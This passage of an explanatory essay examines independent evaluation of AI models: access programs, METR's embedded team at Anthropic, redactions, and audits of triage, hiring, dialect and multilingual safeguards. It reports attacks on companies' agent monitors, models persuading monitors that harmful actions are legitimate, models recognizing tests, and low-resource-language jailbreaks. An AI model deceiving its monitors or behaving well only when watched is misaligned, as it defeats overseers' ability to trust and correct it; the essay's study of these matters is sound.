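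Researchers can also estimate the effect from changes in company policy. Suppose one developer tightens its rules and the number of published tests of its models falls from 100 a year to 80, while tests of its rivals' models rise from 100 to 120. If tests of its models would otherwise have risen in the same way, the new rules prevented about 40 tests a year. Bans, rather than fear, could account for some of that loss, so researchers would also need to know how many accounts the company closed.

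The most convincing evidence would come from a randomized trial. A developer could recruit 200 outsiders who each had a study planned, give them all the same credits, and promise a randomly chosen half that it wouldn't sue them or close their accounts over the work. Because everyone would get the same credits, money couldn't explain a difference between the groups. If 60 of the 100 people with the promise finished their studies and 45 of the 100 without it did, the gap would be 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14 points. Some of the gap might reflect bans during the trial, which the developer could count from its own records. The trial would need far more people to measure the effect on bias audits and safeguard tests separately. It would also miss anyone too wary of the company to sign up.

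## Access that depends on ties to the company

A researcher worried about a ban can ask the company for help or permission. Companies give selected outsiders free credits, looser safeguards, early versions of models and, in a few cases, a desk in the office. These ties make a ban less likely, and some let researchers see far more than they could with an ordinary account. They also give the company more say over who does the research and what the public learns from it.

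### Five parts of independence

An evaluator can be independent of a company in some ways and dependent on it in others, so it helps to ask five separate questions:

- Who selects the evaluator? A company that picks from a pool of applicants can avoid its harshest critics without ever interfering in anyone's work.
- Who pays? An evaluator who hopes for another contract has a reason to be gentle.
- Who sets the questions? A company can welcome tests for weapons risks and never invite a test for racial bias.
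- Who can edit or block publication? Even an unused veto may affect what an evaluator writes.
- Who can end access? An evaluator who can lose her access at any time may save her criticism for the findings that matter most.

Medicine offers some evidence that funding affects results. In a 2017 Cochrane review of drug and device studies, Lundh and colleagues found that studies sponsored by the manufacturer reported favorable results about 1.27 times as often as other studies. The usual measures of study quality didn't explain the gap. Sponsors may choose weak rival treatments for comparison, leave disappointing trials unpublished, or fund the more promising products. A company's money could influence AI evaluations in similar ways without anyone falsifying a result, though the size of the effect in medicine is a poor guide to its size in AI.

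### Free credits for researchers

Researcher access programs create the loosest ties between researchers and a company. In 2025, OpenAI's program offered up to $1,000 in API credits, which expired after a year. The company reviewed applications every three months, and its suggested topics included fairness, social impact and alignment, the effort to make models pursue the goals people intend. Anthropic offered credits for work on safety and alignment topics it considered high priority. Google's program for academics offered credits and higher rate limits.

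OpenAI's $1,000 in credits would cover the inputs for Study A, the résumé comparison, 100 times over. Credits matter more to someone testing AI agents, which can use many tokens on a single task.

Permission would be more valuable than credits to the researchers in Study B, the test of refusals in a little-studied language, but credits don't automatically include it. If OpenAI accepts a proposal to test its safeguards, the researchers can argue that the testing is no longer "unsolicited", though it would be safer to get OpenAI to confirm this in writing.

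Companies that give researchers free credits influence the research by choosing the topics and the applicants, though they usually don't ask to approve the resulting papers. A program devoted to alignment could deny credits to a well-designed bias audit even if nobody at the company objected to the audit.

### Looser safeguards for verified users

Verification programs are for people whose legitimate work sets off a model's safeguards. OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, and Anthropic followed with its Cyber Verification Program. Security professionals who pass the checks get fewer refusals when they look for software vulnerabilities or test a client's defenses. Both companies also have arrangements for life scientists. OpenAI's, announced alongside GPT-5 in 2025, is for vetted institutions working in areas such as biodefense.

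Such a program might have helped the man whom OpenAI banned after he reverse-engineered his own television's software. It is less useful to people who want to test the AI itself, because permission to look for security flaws in a client's network doesn't include permission to jailbreak the model. Study B also needs a model with the same safeguards that everyone else gets.

Bias researchers have no obvious equivalent to the cyber and life-science programs, which weren't designed to grant exceptions to the rules against inferring people's race from photographs.

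Verification also lets the company identify who is testing. Auditors often want to look like ordinary customers so that they get the same service. A company that knows which accounts belong to auditors could treat them differently, and the auditors would have trouble detecting that from their own results.

### Testing under contract before release

Some evaluators test a model before the public can use it, or examine parts of the company that a user account doesn't give access to. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, studies what AI models can do and how they might cause serious harm. Its *Updates* lists pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

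In two other projects, testers spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies. No one with an ordinary account could have done this work, because the monitoring systems run inside the companies.

In return, the company usually gets to review the text before publication. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, METR's Lucas Sato said the published version left out details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He said that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone, and he thought company review was reasonable for a publication that didn't claim to be formal oversight. The omissions sound minor, but readers have to rely on METR's account of them.

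SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, had a similar arrangement when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of chemical and biological risks. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic supplied the unredacted assessment and 110 pages of extra material, then answered more than 70 questions over two months. Anthropic also kept the right to redact or veto the review. SecureBio agreed with Anthropic's risk estimates, which is reassuring, but would be more so if Anthropic could not have blocked the review.

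A company can also decline to be tested. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic did not submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute in September 2026. An audit law could make such testing mandatory.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". A month earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised to bring outside evaluators into the company.

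Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment staff. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic encouraged its employees to speak to the METR employees as they would to a colleague working on alignment risks. The six work under an enforceable contract, and METR keeps them apart from its other staff so that information doesn't spread.

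Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. It argues that evaluators also work with other companies and could accidentally leak architectural details, and that those details rarely matter for judging risk. If they do matter, someone at Anthropic can approve an exception. The worry about leaks is reasonable, since METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, although it believed they hadn't reached any sensitive information.

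The publication terms are unusually favorable to the evaluator. METR may publish its analysis of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safeguards, and Anthropic can't veto it. Anthropic may demand redactions only in categories set in advance, such as text that would reproduce confidential intellectual property. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified and how much access it received. But Anthropic has the final say on what falls into a category, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

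Anthropic gives evaluators three levels of access. METR is so far the only evaluator at the top level, though Anthropic hopes to add more. The others have narrower rights. At the lowest level, Anthropic decides what an evaluator may see and must approve the results before publication. The middle level offers more information and the same freedom to publish that METR has.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom banking regulators place inside large banks. The comparison is fair with regard to access, but a bank can't make the examiners leave, because the regulator's authority comes from the law. Anthropic invited METR, and no law requires it to let METR stay.

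### What METR learned, and what readers can't check

Five days after that announcement, METR published a review of Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risk that its models would act against human intentions in high-stakes settings. METR had begun the work under older terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto the review's publication or redact any part of it. They based the review only on the internal version of Anthropic's report and called their review "relatively lightweight".

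They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 15. But they thought it was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of safeguards or training. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a higher risk.

To judge whether a model could get past the company's internal monitoring, Anthropic had used a benchmark of how well models can hide what they are doing. One objection from Jurkovic and colleagues was that the benchmark was a poor stand-in, partly because it missed cases in which a model persuades the monitor that a harmful action is legitimate. Real incidents later involved that tactic. They recommended attacking the monitoring system from end to end to see what gets through.

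The internal report included examples of worrying behavior and of how the monitoring responded, which the public version lacked. After reading them, the reviewers concluded that the monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. They also raised their estimate of the risk from two ways a model might sabotage safety research. They urged Anthropic to publish four of the items it had withheld.

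This is good evidence that deep access can change an expert's mind. Outside readers learn that the examples made the risk look worse, but not how much worse, and they can't tell whether the reviewers overreacted.

Anthropic did not redact anything from that review, even though it had the right to. It redacted far more from METR's next major publication, an estimate of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees to the project from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, mostly for analyzing data.

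METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the speedup.

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) presents METR's conclusions without "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", which Anthropic redacted. Anthropic's stated aim was to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. METR also wrote that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. That right is broader than the set categories Anthropic had announced in October. METR had started the project two months before that announcement, so older terms may explain the difference.

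The access still produced findings that the public wouldn't otherwise have had. In its August report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less certain. It gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

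That small difference matters because companies set thresholds at which they promise to act. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low in July, but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold by then.

The redactions have since led to a political dispute in Britain. On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4. White (2026) conceded in her letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

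Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that this didn't justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it private. Anthropic had already let METR's staff see the evidence in confidence, so it will need a reason not to trust the committee in the same way.

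### A paid evaluator that is also a customer

Anthropic's partnership with Accenture, a large consulting firm, has very different terms. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced on September 18 that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead the work of evaluating models, testing their safeguards and assessing their alignment. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation.

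Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Accenture also has the largest customer deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't depend on the company financially or operationally.

Accenture as a whole probably doesn't depend on the fees. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, the firm would receive $200 million a year, well under 1 percent of its roughly $70 billion in revenue. But that could be a large sum for the unit that does the evaluations, and losing reliable access to Claude Code might disrupt Accenture's other work.

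Anthropic acknowledges the problem with the funding. It would prefer the money to come from governments or a fund with many contributors, but says that neither source exists yet. It has set a December 15 target for a proposal on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

The money could pay for testing on a scale that nonprofits can't match. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, which is a lot for a nonprofit but far less than the sums Anthropic and Accenture are considering.

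### Scoring the arrangements

In the table below, 1 means the evaluator mostly controls that part of the arrangement, 0 means the company does, and ½ means they share control or the terms vary. "Contracted test" means a test whose publication the company can veto. The scores are rough judgments, and the five parts don't deserve equal weight.

| Form of access | Selection | Payment | Questions | Publication | Ending access | Total |
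|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paid account | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 | 0 | 3½ |
| Verified access | 0 | 1 | ½ | 1 | 0 | 2½ |
| METR inside Anthropic | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 2 |
| Researcher access program | 0 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 0 | 1½ |
| Contracted test | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Accenture inside Anthropic | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |

An ordinary paid account scores highest for independence, although it teaches a researcher the least about the company. The company doesn't select her, she pays her own bill, and she can publish what she likes. The main weaknesses of this access are that the terms forbid some of her questions and that the company can close her account.

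METR scores 1 for payment because free tokens are a small part of its support. Accenture scores 0 for publication because Anthropic gives its other partners narrower rights than it gives METR, though those terms may loosen as the work develops. Every arrangement scores 0 for ending access, and only a binding promise or a law would change that.

### How deep access needs to go

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues proposed a common vocabulary in January 2026, in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They distinguish what evaluators can do with a model, what the company tells them about it, and how much time they get. Their three levels combine these:

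- AL1: evaluators send inputs and read outputs (black-box access), with minimal information about the model.
- AL2: evaluators also get a partial view of how the model works (gray-box access) and substantial information.
- AL3: evaluators can examine the model's internals (white-box access) and get comprehensive information.

The paper argues that more access makes evaluators less likely to miss a danger but increases the security risks and the work for both sides. Labels like these would help readers, because "outside experts tested the model" could describe two days with an API key or three months in the company's offices.

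Three researchers from Apollo Research, a London-based group that tests whether models deceive people, co-wrote *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). The paper argues that testers who see only a model's answers may miss rare failures and can't easily tell what causes the ones they find. With the model's weights, they can search for failures more efficiently, inspect the calculations behind an answer, and retrain the model slightly to find out whether it has hidden abilities.

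The argument has become stronger as models have learned to recognize tests. If a model behaves well because its input looks like a test, more good answers add little reassurance. Apollo ran into this problem when testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026. The model's output mentioned that it might be in a test so often that Apollo didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

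METR (2026) had the same concern about Anthropic's own alignment tests of that model. After reading an unredacted report, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. However, it was confident partly because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

Deeper access can help bias research too. In Study A, the researcher sees only whether the chatbot recommends an interview. Suppose it would recommend the same résumé 70 percent of the time under a white-sounding name and 66 percent of the time under a Black-sounding one. On a single try, both copies will often get the same answer. If the company let her read the probabilities directly, one pair would show the 4-point gap. If the gap varied between résumés with a standard deviation of 10 points, 100 pairs would give a margin of error of

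1.96 × 10 / √100 ≈ 2 points

which is the precision that took 1,000 pairs in the original design. The method is harder to apply to models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because the final probability depends on what they happened to write.

Access doesn't guarantee a good evaluation. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has argued that evaluators also need the right expertise and methods others can repeat. Reproducing a test may require the model's weights. She also warned that testing a model alone can miss the effect of its surrounding software, which may let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

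### Are the evaluators independent enough?

The newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't check Anthropic at all, because it isn't truly independent, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of those people. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

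A week after the METR announcement, the law professor Evelyn Aswad questioned whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. Her article, *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026), appeared in the online journal Just Security.

METR's published work is the best response to the charge about social ties. It has reported that Anthropic's monitoring is weaker than it looks, that a warning threshold may have been crossed, and that the company removed most of its best evidence. Few evaluators under a company's influence would have published all that. Friendship could still affect the judgments readers can't see, such as which explanation of an ambiguous incident seems more plausible.

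The complaint about staffing also has some merit. Two and a half people working for 11 weeks is about half a year of one person's time, which isn't much for a company whose research is accelerating. Six embedded employees are an improvement, but they can't look at everything, and they have to rely on Anthropic's staff to tell them where to look.

METR has never claimed the authority that SE Gyges says it lacks. In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR explained that it hadn't meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. The danger is that politicians and customers will treat its reviews as an audit anyway. Anthropic's plan to have several embedded teams publish separate analyses would reduce dependence on one group's judgment, but Anthropic would still choose the teams.

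### Who is left out

Deep access favors organizations that already have lawyers, secure computers and contacts at the company. A lecturer at a small university may have none of these, and she can't easily spend 11 weeks in San Francisco while teaching. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues found that consumer companies were more willing to let academics than unaffiliated researchers test their products, and AI companies may well have the same preference.

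Access is harder to get for researchers in poorer countries. A program that offers credits only where the company sells its API excludes some of them, and others may struggle with visas or with contracts under foreign law. This especially limits tests like Study B, which needs a native speaker, because many speakers of little-studied languages live far from any AI company's office.

Journalists can rarely let a company approve their stories, so most contracted testing is closed to them. Academic programs may not admit them either. Artists have even less to offer in a negotiation. Reid Southen showed that Midjourney's image generator reproduced film stills, but he had no laboratory, and Midjourney had little reason to invite someone collecting evidence of copying.

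Even qualified bias researchers may find that no developer offers access for their subject. None of the engagements METR lists is about discrimination. SecureBio studies biological threats, and the work Anthropic has listed for Accenture covers alignment and safeguards. Accenture knows how businesses use AI, so it might eventually look at uses such as hiring. An embedded bias team could check unreleased models for unequal treatment and examine the training behind it, but no major developer is publicly known to have invited one.

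Adding embedded teams would help only a few more people. Five teams the size of METR's would have 30 members, far fewer than the hundreds who signed the 2024 open letter.

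## Which flaws go unfound, and why scale matters

Embedded teams see things that no outsider can, but they are few, and none is publicly known to test for bias. How much that matters depends on what everyone else would find. The argument that deterring independent researchers leaves the public worse off has five premises:

- Companies' own testing misses some flaws.
- Outsiders find flaws that the companies miss.
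- Fear of bans and lawsuits reduces outside testing.
- A flaw does more harm when more people use the product.
- Nothing else finds what the deterred researchers would have found.

The argument depends on all five. If user complaints exposed every serious flaw within a day, for example, it would hardly matter how many researchers had given up testing. The evidence that fear reduces testing comes mostly from related fields and a few researchers' testimony, so the effect is probably real, but nobody knows how large it is.

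### Rare flaws in a very large product

Suppose a chatbot has as many weekly users as ChatGPT, 1.2 billion, and they have about seven conversations each, or 8 billion a week in total. If it gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of every million, it does so 8,000 times a week, and 80,000 times if the company takes ten weeks to notice.

Before release, the company tried the chatbot on 100,000 typical prompts. The chance that a test triggers a flaw at least once is

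1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the share of prompts that trigger it and n is the number of prompts. Here the chance is only about 9.5 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing the flaw once, the company would need about 3 million typical prompts.

Now suppose the flaw occurs in only one language, which accounts for 0.1 percent of conversations, and appears in one of every 1,000 conversations in that language. Its rate across all conversations is still one in a million. The company's typical sample contains about 100 prompts in that language, so the company still has a 9.5 percent chance of finding the flaw. Someone who sends 3,000 prompts in that language has about a 95 percent chance.

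She needs a thousandth as many prompts as the company because she is looking in the right place. If she had picked the wrong language, she would have found nothing. One outsider isn't necessarily a better tester than the company, but many outsiders with different languages, jobs and worries will look in more places. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) similarly argues for drawing on thousands of specialists around the world.

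Public safety tests are mostly in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were entirely in English. The companies' private tests may cover more languages, but outsiders can't check.

The harm a flaw causes depends on how serious the errors are as well as how many people use the product. Eight wrong answers about chest pain do more damage than eight thousand about football. A bigger company has more money for testing and more complaints to learn from. But popularity alone doesn't make a flaw rarer, so as more people use the product, the flaw affects more of them until someone finds and fixes it.

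### Medical advice and people in crisis

On January 7, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which can suggest how urgently a user should see a doctor. Less than seven weeks later, a team at a New York hospital system published an evaluation of the product's safety. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes it as the first independent evaluation.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) used 60 patient descriptions written by clinicians. The researchers sent ChatGPT Health 16 versions of each, varying the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. Three physicians had already decided how urgent each case was.

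In 33 of 64 responses about an asthma attack or a dangerous complication of diabetes, ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going straight to an emergency department. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 mistakes. ChatGPT Health made none in 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke.

The team also checked when the product displayed a banner linking to a suicide hotline. For one patient who had suicidal thoughts and a method in mind, the banner appeared in all 16 versions of his message without laboratory results, but in none of the 16 that included normal results. Across 14 descriptions of suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared for only four, and it was more reliable for a patient who had no method in mind than for those who did.

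The team found no significant effect of race or sex, but there were too few mistakes to rule one out. The data are consistent with urgency being underestimated anywhere from 8 percentage points less often for Black patients than for white patients to 14 points more often.

Other outsiders soon questioned the emergency result. Ramaswamy and colleagues had made the chatbot pick one of four letters and forbidden it to ask questions, which isn't how people normally use it. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same four emergency descriptions to six general-purpose models instead of ChatGPT Health, which wasn't available in their region. The models underestimated the urgency in 17 percent of responses under the original format, 21 percent when they got a naturally worded message but had to answer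 with a letter, and 50 percent when they answered in their own words. Many of the free-text answers told the patient to check something and seek emergency care depending on what they found.

The figure of 33 in 64 is therefore a poor estimate of how often real patients get bad advice. According to Medical Economics, OpenAI raised a similar objection, saying it had designed the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. The objection is less convincing for the banner, which appeared inconsistently even though the format stayed the same.

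OpenAI knew that emergencies were a risk, because HealthBench, its own set of medical tests, included them. It isn't clear whether the company had noticed the problem with the banner before launch, or what it has changed since. Stanford HAI points out that developers don't release internal tests in a form others can repeat, so an outsider often can't tell a flaw the company missed from one it knew about and accepted. This makes it harder to prove that company testing misses flaws, but patients are better off learning of the flaw either way.

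OpenAI has disclosed that more than a million ChatGPT users a week send messages with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, according to Medical Economics. If a safeguard failed for 1 percent of them, that would be more than 10,000 people a week.

*Large language models for late-life depression* (2026) compared three chatbots on older patients' problems, including 30 responses per chatbot to patients in crisis. ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in 12 of the 30, Google's Gemini in eight, and Doubao, a Chinese chatbot from ByteDance, in four. Completeness is a demanding standard, so many of the other answers may have been partly useful. Neither study provides much evidence about teenagers, since the youngest suicidal patient Ramaswamy and colleagues describe is 22.

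### Hiring and dialect

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran what amounts to a much larger version of Study A, the résumé comparison. They gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of job applicants who differed only in name, and asked for a one-word decision on whether to call each applicant. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, which dates from 2023, only the white-sounding name got a call in 953 pairs, and only the Black-sounding name did in 443. The gap is

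(953 − 443) / 24,024 ≈ 2.12 percentage points

with a margin of error of about 0.3. Study A's 1,000 pairs would have given a margin of about 1.5 points for that model, just enough to detect the gap.

None of the 13 newer models significantly favored white-sounding names. Nine favored Black-sounding names, by as much as 3.01 points in a small version of Meta's Llama, and four, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini from March 2026, showed no significant gap. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' efforts to remove the old bias first overshot and then came closer to neutral. This is a guess, because they couldn't see how the companies trained the models. The developers evidently knew that racial bias was a risk, but it isn't clear whether they had measured the reversal.

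Another audit, *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), tested salary estimates using 12 versions of 2,484 real-looking résumés, with identical qualifications but different signs of gender and race. Five mostly older models estimated a salary for each résumé while playing either an ordinary recruiter or a senior one. For every combination of model and role, the average estimate was between 0.98 and 2.82 percent higher for men than for women. Some of this gap came from adjectives the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Where the name, title and pronouns had a measurable effect on their own, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap.

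Most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested favored women for interviews. The two audits used different résumés and mostly different models, so they don't contradict each other. But a company that tested only interview decisions could conclude that its model treated women fairly, or even favored them, and miss that it suggested lower salaries for them. Keita and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks, in which simple instructions against bias stopped working once the researchers added realistic details about the job. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 points, in favor of Black and female candidates.

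The best example of outsiders finding a different kind of flaw involves dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarizes a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues, which tested models that are now outdated. The models produced fairly positive stereotypes when a prompt mentioned that someone was African American, but negative ones when only the person's dialect suggested it. The difference was especially large in the study's newer models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. That training had apparently improved the answers to questions about race without removing the prejudice, so the models would have done well on a test that named the race.

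More recent audits show that the problem persists, at least in downloadable models. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six, and all of them tended to continue a text in standard English even when it began in African American English. When models labeled the emotional tone of the same text in both dialects, the labels differed for 15 to 53 percent of the pairs. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C., 2026) found more bias when a model was given both versions together, so tests that present one text at a time may underestimate the problem. An employer who asks a chatbot to rank several cover letters is making that sort of comparison.

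### Safeguards in less-used languages

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that in 2023, Yong and colleagues got GPT-4 to give harmful answers 79 percent of the time by using little-studied languages. The leading models have improved a great deal since then.

*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) repeated an older multilingual test on 13 models in ten languages. Across 81,900 responses, the models answered unsafely 24.5 percent of the time in the languages with the least training material and 22.2 percent in those with the most, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap was much larger for some models, including 17.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect safety scores both in English and across all four languages tested, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored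 0.65 in English and 0.53 across all four.

In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) came closest to Study B, the test of refusals in a little-studied language. For each of ten African languages, they had xAI's Grok 3 write about 1,000 dangerous and 1,000 harmless requests in English, set in countries where people speak the language. They then machine-translated the requests, and native speakers checked both the requests and the translations. An AI grader scored how safely each model responded, from 0 to 100.

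| Model | How outsiders reach it | English | African languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Hosted | 98.8 | 96.7 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Hosted | 87.8 | 82.7 | 5.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Download | 87.5 | 68.5 | 19.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Download | 76.0 | 32.2 | 43.8 |

Study B would probably find only a small problem in GPT-5.6 Luna. That is good news for its users, and a reason not to assume that there is a severe flaw in every untested language.

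Azime and colleagues also found that weaker models often failed to help with a dangerous request only because they produced garbled text. Study B includes harmless requests to detect this problem. Such a model could start helping with dangerous requests if it learned the language better.

The companies' safeguards hindered the research because some models refused to write test scenarios about sensitive subjects, and some refused to grade the answers to dangerous requests. The project also wasn't wholly independent of the industry, since Google's charitable arm helped fund it and one author works at the research lab of Cohere, an AI developer. Lee's team came from a South Korean government institute and Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with data.

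A much smaller study, *LSR* (Faruna, 2026), had no such backing. It tested Gemini 2.5 Flash in English and four West African languages, including Igala, which has only about 2 million speakers. The model refused about 90 percent of harmful requests in English, but only 35 to 55 percent in the others. These numbers aren't reliable, because Faruna used just 14 prompts per language, worded the English ones more bluntly, and looked for English phrases to identify refusals, so a refusal in Yoruba could count as a harmful answer. Still, the study gave better-funded researchers a reason to check languages they might otherwise have ignored. It isn't clear whether Google knew of a problem in those languages or changed anything after the study.

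### When many products share a flaw

A flaw can spread in several ways. Thousands of businesses may build products on the same hosted model, and each product can inherit the model's flaws. Other developers may download a model, train it a little further and release it under a new name with some of its flaws intact. Even models that different companies build separately learn from much of the same internet text, so they can share flaws.

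Sharing a model affects which people its mistakes hurt, as well as how many. Suppose each of ten employers wrongly turns down one qualified applicant in ten. If the employers make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten turn down a given qualified applicant is one in 10 billion. If they all use a model that makes the same mistakes every time, the chance is one in ten.

In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims, still unproven, that its screening software discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. Gao and colleagues say that virtually all Fortune 500 companies use the software.

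The evidence of shared flaws is stronger in medicine. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases in 32 versions each, changing only the patient's social background. Across more than 1.7 million outputs, the models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labeled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. They recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients. The pattern was consistent across all nine models. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* reports a similar result from ten models and 136,000 responses about digestive complaints. The odds that a model recommended a mental health assessment were about 1.6 times as high for Black unhoused patients as for the comparison group.

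Training data may explain some of this overlap. According to *Dialect vs Demographics*, the filters developers use to clean training text remove a disproportionate amount of African American writing, which makes up at most 0.18 percent of documents in major datasets. Developers that use similar filters could produce models with similar prejudices without copying one another.

But models don't share every flaw. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, the small Llama had the largest gap in favor of Black-sounding names, while a bigger Llama had no significant gap. An auditor who finds a flaw in one model has good reason to check others but can't assume they share it. Outsiders are well placed to make these comparisons because a developer has less reason to publish an audit of its rivals. When many products depend on the same model, correcting that model can also fix most of them at once.

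### Where losing a few testers matters most

Fear will affect some kinds of research more than others. Suppose each tester has a 10 percent chance of finding a particular flaw within a year, and fear drives away half of the testers. The table shows the chance that at least one remaining tester will find the flaw.

| Testers without deterrence | Chance of finding the flaw | Chance after half of them quit |
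|---|---|---|
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 88% | 65% |
| 2 | 19% | 10% |

When 100 people are looking for the same flaw, deterrence makes almost no difference to the chance that someone finds it. This may be roughly the situation for common English jailbreaks, on which researchers have published many papers. With 20 testers, deterrence lowers the chance by 23 percentage points. A flaw with only two potential testers will probably go unfound for the year anyway, but losing one of them cuts the chance of discovery nearly in half.

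The calculation assumes that testers work independently. If they copy one another's methods, as Longpre and colleagues say many do, 100 testers may find only as many flaws as 20 independent ones would. The public then loses most when fear drives away a tester who would have tried something new, and Igala may have only one such tester.

### Can companies find these flaws without outsiders?

A company can run far more tests than any university. The earlier example would take 3 million typical prompts, or about 3 billion tokens if each prompt uses 1,000. Google's API handles that many in around six seconds. The company can also search real conversations, and no outsider has comparable data. The flaw appears in those conversations 8,000 times a week, although privacy rules may limit what the company can read.

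Sending many prompts is enough to find a flaw only if someone recognizes the flaw when it appears. Suppose the company sends 10 million typical prompts, which should trigger it about ten times. If the company's grading software wrongly flags one answer in 1,000, the ten real cases will be mixed in with about 10,000 false alarms. The software might not flag a bias like the one in GPT-3.5 at all, because each decision looks reasonable on its own. The company has to think of comparing pairs of decisions, and once it does, it can run the test better than Study A could.

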